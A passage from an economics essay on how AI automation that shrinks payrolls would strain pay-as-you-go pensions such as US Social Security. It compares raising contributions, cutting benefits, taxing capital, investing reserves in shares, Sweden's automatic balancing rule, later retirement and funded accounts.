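The repayment is difficult to collect because people who lost their stake in a failed business or spent it on medical care may leave nothing. If a fifth of owners couldn't repay, the next cohort's stakes would be 20 percent smaller unless the others paid more or the government raised a tax. A fund spreads these losses over everyone from the start, but its beneficiaries can't decide how to use the capital.

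## Pension systems when payrolls shrink

Public funds and capital accounts would move income from capital to the young. Public pensions already move a great deal of income from the young to the old, mostly from wages. In a pay-as-you-go pension, current workers pay for the pensions of current retirees. In a funded pension, people buy assets while they work and live on them in retirement. If AI replaces much labor income, pay-as-you-go pensions will lose revenue just as funded pensions may start to earn more.

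Suppose $L_t$ workers each earn $w_t$ and contribute a fraction $\tau$ of it. A generation later they receive what the next cohort contributes, so the return on their contributions is

$$\frac{\tau\, w_{t+1}L_{t+1}}{\tau\, w_t L_t} = \frac{w_{t+1}L_{t+1}}{w_t L_t}$$

If the contribution rate stays the same, a pay-as-you-go pension's return equals the growth rate of the wage bill, the total of everyone's wages. A funded pension earns the return on capital. Henry Aaron showed in 1966 that pay-as-you-go is the better deal for every generation if the wage bill's growth rate exceeds the return on capital.

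Official US projections assume that payrolls will grow. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), which covers the public pension and disability program, assumes that after 2035 average wages will grow by 1.14 percent a year after inflation and the labor force by 0.1 percent. Together, these imply payroll growth of about 1.24 percent a year. The agency's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) assumes that government bonds will eventually pay 2.3 percent after inflation. Over thirty years, $1,000 would grow to about $1,450 at the payroll growth rate and $1,980 at the bond rate.

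The gap between pension and capital returns is much wider in the running example. Before robots improve, the wage bill is constant, so a pay-as-you-go pension returns what people paid in, while money invested in capital doubles. People who retire just as wages fall by 29 percent get back 71 cents per dollar of contributions, while a dollar invested in capital returns 4 dollars. If the next generation is also 20 percent smaller, they get back 57 cents per dollar of contributions.

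A retiree who lives on a pension funded by payroll contributions has a claim on young people's wages, not on profits. Retirees without savings of their own therefore lose from automation along with the young, unless the government makes workers pay more.

### Lower benefits or higher contributions

Social Security contributions are 12.4 percent of wages, split equally between employees and employers. If wages fall by 29 percent, either benefits have to fall by 29 percent too, or the contribution rate has to rise to about 17.5 percent (12.4 / 0.71). The table shows both choices for each $100 of wages before the fall. It assumes that people save 30 percent of their take-home pay, which is still enough for the economy to use robots both before and after they improve.

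| | Before | Benefits fall | Contributions rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | $100 | $70.70 | $70.70 |
| Contribution rate | 12.4% | 12.4% | 17.5% |
| Pension per retiree | $12.40 | $8.80 | $12.40 |
| Take-home pay | $87.60 | $61.90 | $58.30 |
| Saving | $26.30 | $18.60 | $17.50 |

Raising contributions protects retirees, but it reduces saving by 6 percent more than cutting benefits does. If workers expect to receive the larger pension themselves, they save even less, and the difference grows to about 10 percent. They get their extra contributions back in retirement without any return, whereas the same money invested in robots would have quadrupled. This costs each later cohort about 4 percent of its lifetime resources.

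In the running example, less saving means fewer robots but doesn't lower wages any further. If capital instead consists of equipment that people use, and receives a third of income, less saving also lowers wages. With 6 percent less capital, wages fall by another 2 percent, so the contribution rate has to rise to 17.9 percent, which reduces saving again. The rate eventually settles at about 18.1 percent, with 10 percent less capital and 3 percent lower wages than if benefits had fallen.

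### Social Security's position today

Social Security is short of money even without any effect from AI. Its retirement fund can pay full benefits until the fourth quarter of 2032, according to the Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). After that, income will cover 78 percent of benefits. If Congress let the retirement and disability funds share their reserves, they could pay full benefits until the third quarter of 2034, and income would then cover 83 percent.

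The program's trustees estimate the gap over the next 75 years at 4.42 percent of taxable payroll, the wages on which people pay contributions. Last year they estimated 3.82 percent, and the increase comes mostly from lower expected birth rates. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Social Security Outlook, June 2026* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.65 percent and calculates that closing it would take a contribution rate of 17.1 percent. The running example requires almost the same rate increase, but for a different reason. If both problems occurred together and benefits stayed as promised, the rate would have to be about 24 percent.

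The program also taxes only the first $184,500 of a person's yearly earnings. The share of covered earnings subject to the tax fell from 88.6 percent in 1984 to 82.6 percent in 2000, as the pay of very high earners grew much faster than everyone else's. The Social Security Administration estimates that the share was 82.9 percent in 2024. Taxable payroll is now only about a third of GDP.

The projections also assume that labor's share of income will recover. By the trustees' measure, which includes the income of the self-employed, workers received 58.0 percent of GDP in 2025. The Social Security Administration assumes this share will rise to 61.2 percent by 2035, or to 60.5 percent in its pessimistic case. If the share stayed at 58.0 percent, payroll in 2035 would be about 5 percent smaller than projected, and the program would at first lose income equal to about 0.7 percent of payroll. None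 of the three official scenarios shows what would happen if AI kept pushing labor's share down.

### How AI could improve or worsen the finances

Faster productivity growth helps Social Security if it raises wages. The program sets a new retiree's benefit according to average wages, but afterward raises it only with prices. After ten years of retirement, a benefit has fallen 9 percent relative to current wages if real wages grow by 1 percent a year, and 18 percent if they grow by 2 percent. Faster wage growth therefore makes existing pensions easier for workers to pay for, but leaves retirees further behind them.

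In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) show how much this effect could matter for the whole federal budget. In their most favorable scenario, AI adds half a percentage point to yearly productivity growth in most of the private economy, and everyone's income rises in proportion. After thirty years, GDP is 16 percent higher and federal debt is lower by 39 percent of GDP than they would otherwise be. Most of that improvement, 30 points, comes from benefits and other spending that grow more slowly than the economy. Higher tax revenue relative to GDP contributes only 2 points. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would let retirees' relative incomes fall that much, so part of the improvement may not happen.

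Their least favorable scenario has even faster productivity growth, but all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital and 6 percent fewer people work. If the people who lost their jobs had average taxable earnings, payroll would be 6 percent smaller. At this year's level of spending, the cost of Social Security would rise from 15.4 to 16.4 percent of payroll. The program would be closer to running out of money even though the economy would be richer.

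Job losses do more lasting damage to the program than pay cuts that reduce payroll by the same amount. When average pay falls, new retirees' benefits eventually fall too. But the benefit formula uses average pay per worker, so a drop in the number of workers doesn't lower benefits. If AI mainly eliminates low-paid entry-level jobs, the remaining workers' average pay rises, and new retirees receive higher benefits from a smaller payroll. A sudden pay cut also leaves neighboring cohorts with very different pensions, because the formula uses average wages in the year a person turns 60. Someone who turns 60 just before the cut keeps a pension based on the old wages.

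Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, find that losing highly paid office jobs would have an outsize effect on federal revenue. The effect on Social Security would be smaller because earnings above a limit aren't taxed. The program loses about $22,900 a year in contributions whether the lost job paid $184,500 or $500,000. Price and Suresh also consider AI so cheap that prices and profits fall. Falling prices would be a problem for Social Security because the law doesn't allow benefits to fall with them, so pensions would buy more while payroll shrank.

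Estimates of AI's near-term effect on total revenue are positive but small. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) reports that John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project rapid AI growth would add up to $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if labor's share of income didn't fall. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) compares the $216 billion with a projected deficit of $2.2 trillion that year.

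The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) considers it nearly implausible that labor's share of income will fall far enough within ten years to reduce tax revenue below today's level, noting that the share stayed mostly between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023. But a pension program with a growing number of retirees needs its revenue to rise. The Social Security Administration expects costs to reach 20.5 percent of payroll by 2085, while income stays near 13 percent.

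Social Security's actuaries see no consensus on how much AI will raise productivity. They note that growth has recently been slower than the long-run rate they assume, so a boost from AI would help the economy reach the rate already in the projections. In their optimistic case, which assumes more favorable birth rates and other conditions as well as faster growth, the combined reserves would last until 2048. Faster growth would probably delay the shortfall but is unlikely to remove the need for reform.

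### Taxing more kinds of income

In his Feldstein Lecture in July, the economist Mark Duggan listed four ways to bring the program closer to balance: raising the contribution rate, cutting benefits, widening the base of taxable wages and raising the retirement age (NBER, *Mark Duggan Presents 2026 Martin Feldstein Lecture*, 2026). If AI replaces labor income, the higher rate and wider wage base would both draw on shrinking payrolls.

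Taxing all wages instead of only the first $184,500 would bring in about 2.6 percent of present taxable payroll, more than half of the 75-year gap, if high earners received no extra benefits in return. Well-paid workers would bear the cost, and they may include the programmers and lawyers whose pay AI threatens.

A tax on capital income would hold up better than a payroll tax. The 75-year gap is about 1.5 percent of GDP. If capital income after depreciation is a quarter of GDP, a 6 percent tax on it would raise that amount. If AI then moved another 5 percent of GDP from wages to profits, the tax would raise another 0.3 percent of GDP, which would replace most of the lost payroll contributions. Retirees who own capital would pay much of this tax, so they would help fund the pensions of retirees who don't. France has financed part of its social insurance this way since 1991, through a tax on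 most kinds of income, including investment income. OpenAI has proposed taxes on automated labor and on capital returns from AI to protect programs such as Social Security, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*.

The objection to funding pensions from general taxes is partly political, because those pensions have to compete with everything else the government pays for. President Franklin Roosevelt defended payroll contributions because they gave people a moral and political right to their pensions. With them in place, he said in 1941, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program" (quoted in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck*).

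### Investing the reserves in shares

By law, Social Security can hold its reserves only in US government securities, so it gains nothing directly when AI raises profits. Shares would probably earn more. If they returned 3 percentage points more than bonds, the $2.6 trillion of reserves would earn another $77 billion a year. But spending will exceed income by about $204 billion this year, so the reserves would still run out.

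A larger fund needs new money. Canada began investing its pension reserves in shares in the late 1990s, but it raised contributions from 5.6 percent of pay in 1996 to 9.9 percent in 2003, so workers at the time paid for the fund. Senators Bill Cassidy and Tim Kaine proposed in 2025 that the US government borrow $1.5 trillion for a separate investment fund. If the fund's returns exceeded its borrowing rate by the same 3 percentage points, it would earn about $45 billion a year after interest, but future taxpayers would bear the same risk as with any fund that borrows to buy shares.

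### Automatic balancing in Sweden

Sweden's pension system adjusts benefits without a new vote. People contribute 18.5 percent of their pay, of which 16 points go to a pay-as-you-go pension and 2.5 points to a funded account. Pay-as-you-go pensions follow average incomes, so if pay falls, existing retirees share the loss. A further rule applies if the system owes more than it can expect to pay. Each year, the pension agency calculates

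$$\text{balance ratio} = \frac{\text{value of future contributions} + \text{reserves}}{\text{pensions owed}}$$

If the ratio is below 1, pensions and the rights that workers have built up grow more slowly, or shrink, until the system is back in balance. Suppose contributions are worth 85, reserves 15 and promised pensions 100, so the ratio is 1. If job losses reduce contributions by 29 percent, the ratio falls to about 0.75, and pensions eventually have to fall by a quarter. If the reserves are in shares that double in value because of AI, the ratio is 0.90 and a 10 percent cut is enough.

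The rule took effect after the financial crisis and lowered pensions by about 3 percent in 2010 and 4 percent in 2011. The government softened the first cut by spreading it over several years and reducing taxes on pensioners. Even with an automatic rule, politicians could therefore pass some of the cost to other taxpayers. The United States also has a much harsher automatic adjustment. If Congress does nothing, all retirees will lose 22 percent of their benefits at once in 2032, when today's youngest retirees turn 68, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026).

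### Retiring later

Raising the retirement age saves money because people contribute for longer and collect benefits for fewer years. It places the whole cost on people who haven't retired yet. If the age for a full pension rose from 67 to 69 under the current formula, someone who still retired at 67 would receive about 13 percent less every month for life, a cut they could avoid by working until 69.

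Whether people can choose to work longer depends on the supply of jobs. *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned*, by the Boston College economist Sanzenbacher, discusses older workers who retire instead of adapting to AI. For people who can't find work at 67, a later retirement age is a benefit cut, and the government collects no extra contributions from them.

Raising the retirement age could also make it harder for young people to get hired. Comparing many countries, Jonathan Gruber and David Wise found no sign that employment of older people reduces jobs for the young over the long run. But Tito Boeri, Pietro Garibaldi and Espen Moen found that Italian firms hired fewer young people after a 2011 reform suddenly made their older employees delay retirement. The Italian case is probably the better guide if AI is already reducing entry-level hiring.

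### Paying for two pensions

Compulsory funded accounts would give workers capital. In the running example, if workers put 12.4 percent of their wages into such accounts, their contributions fall by 29 percent when robots improve, but each dollar returns twice as much, so their pension rises by 41 percent. A pay-as-you-go pension with the same contribution rate falls by 29 percent.

Switching to funded pensions is difficult because today's retirees still need their pensions, so one cohort has to pay for them while saving for its own retirement. If each dollar saved grows to four dollars by retirement, workers have to save only 3.1 percent of their wages to match the pension that 12.4 percent buys under pay-as-you-go. The table shows what each cohort pays as a percentage of its wages, assuming that wages and pensions have already fallen.

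| | Taxes | Saving for own pension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-you-go continues | 12.4% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Cohort that makes the switch | 12.4% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Every later cohort | 0% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Every later cohort, if the government borrows to spare the first | 9.3% | 3.1% | 12.4% |

One cohort gives up 3.1 percent of its wages so that every later cohort can keep 9.3 percent more. That looks like a bargain, but it is an ordinary investment at the market return. In present value, the later gains are worth

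$$\frac{9.3}{4}+\frac{9.3}{4^2}+\frac{9.3}{4^3}+\dots = \frac{9.3}{4-1} = 3.1$$

which is exactly what the switch costs. If the government borrows the 3.1 percent instead, it owes 12.4 percent of wages a generation later. It can borrow 3.1 percent again, but has to raise the other 9.3 percent in taxes. Later cohorts are then back where they started. The first generation of retirees in a pay-as-you-go system received pensions without having contributed, and someone has to pay for that gift, whether through low returns, taxes or interest.

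With better robots, the switch imposes a double burden of 3.1 percent of wages, down from 18.6 percent at the old return of 2. A levy of about 4 percent on the first retirees' extra income from robots would cover this burden, so no young cohort would have to pay twice. Later cohorts would have about 10 percent more to spend over their lifetimes.

A switch to personal accounts in the United States would begin from a deficit. In 2005, President George W. Bush proposed letting workers put up to 4 percentage points of their contributions into such accounts. If every worker diverted the full 4 points today, Social Security would lose about $430 billion a year, on top of its present shortfall. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent once called the new Trump accounts a "back door for privatizing Social Security" but now insists that retirees will lose no benefits, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Social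 Security faces a 24% cut in 2032*.

Funded accounts also depend on contributions from wages. A person whose job disappears at 30 stops contributing, and accounts lack a formula like Social Security's, which replaces a larger share of low earnings. Accounts are also not completely safe from governments. In 2014, Poland moved about half of the assets in its private pension funds into the state system.

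### Buying AI shares at high prices

The 41 percent gain is based on the assumption that savers can buy new robots at cost. A pension fund mostly buys existing shares, whose prices may already include expected AI profits, so it loses money if companies don't earn those profits. A fund that tracks the whole market can't avoid this, because AI companies take up more of the index as their prices rise. If they make up 40 percent of it and then lose half their value, the fund loses 20 percent of its value.

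A lasting fall in share prices usually hurts savers more the closer they are to retirement. Suppose someone invests $3,000 a year in shares for forty years, at a 4 percent return, and expects to retire with $285,000. If share prices fall permanently by 40 percent just before retirement, the loss is $114,000. If they fall after only five years of contributions, the final balance is about $26,000, or 9 percent, smaller. It could even be larger than planned if low prices mean higher returns on the remaining 35 years of contributions. The people most at risk are therefore those who buy throughout an AI boom and retire just after it ends.

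Combining the two systems reduces both risks. For someone who would otherwise receive equal amounts from a pay-as-you-go pension and a funded one, the changes in the running example raise total retirement income by 6 percent. If AI disappoints instead, and wages hold steady while shares lose 40 percent, total income falls by 20 percent. But the combination protects only people who have had time to build up the funded half, which excludes workers close to retirement who have relied on Social Security if payrolls shrink in the next few years.
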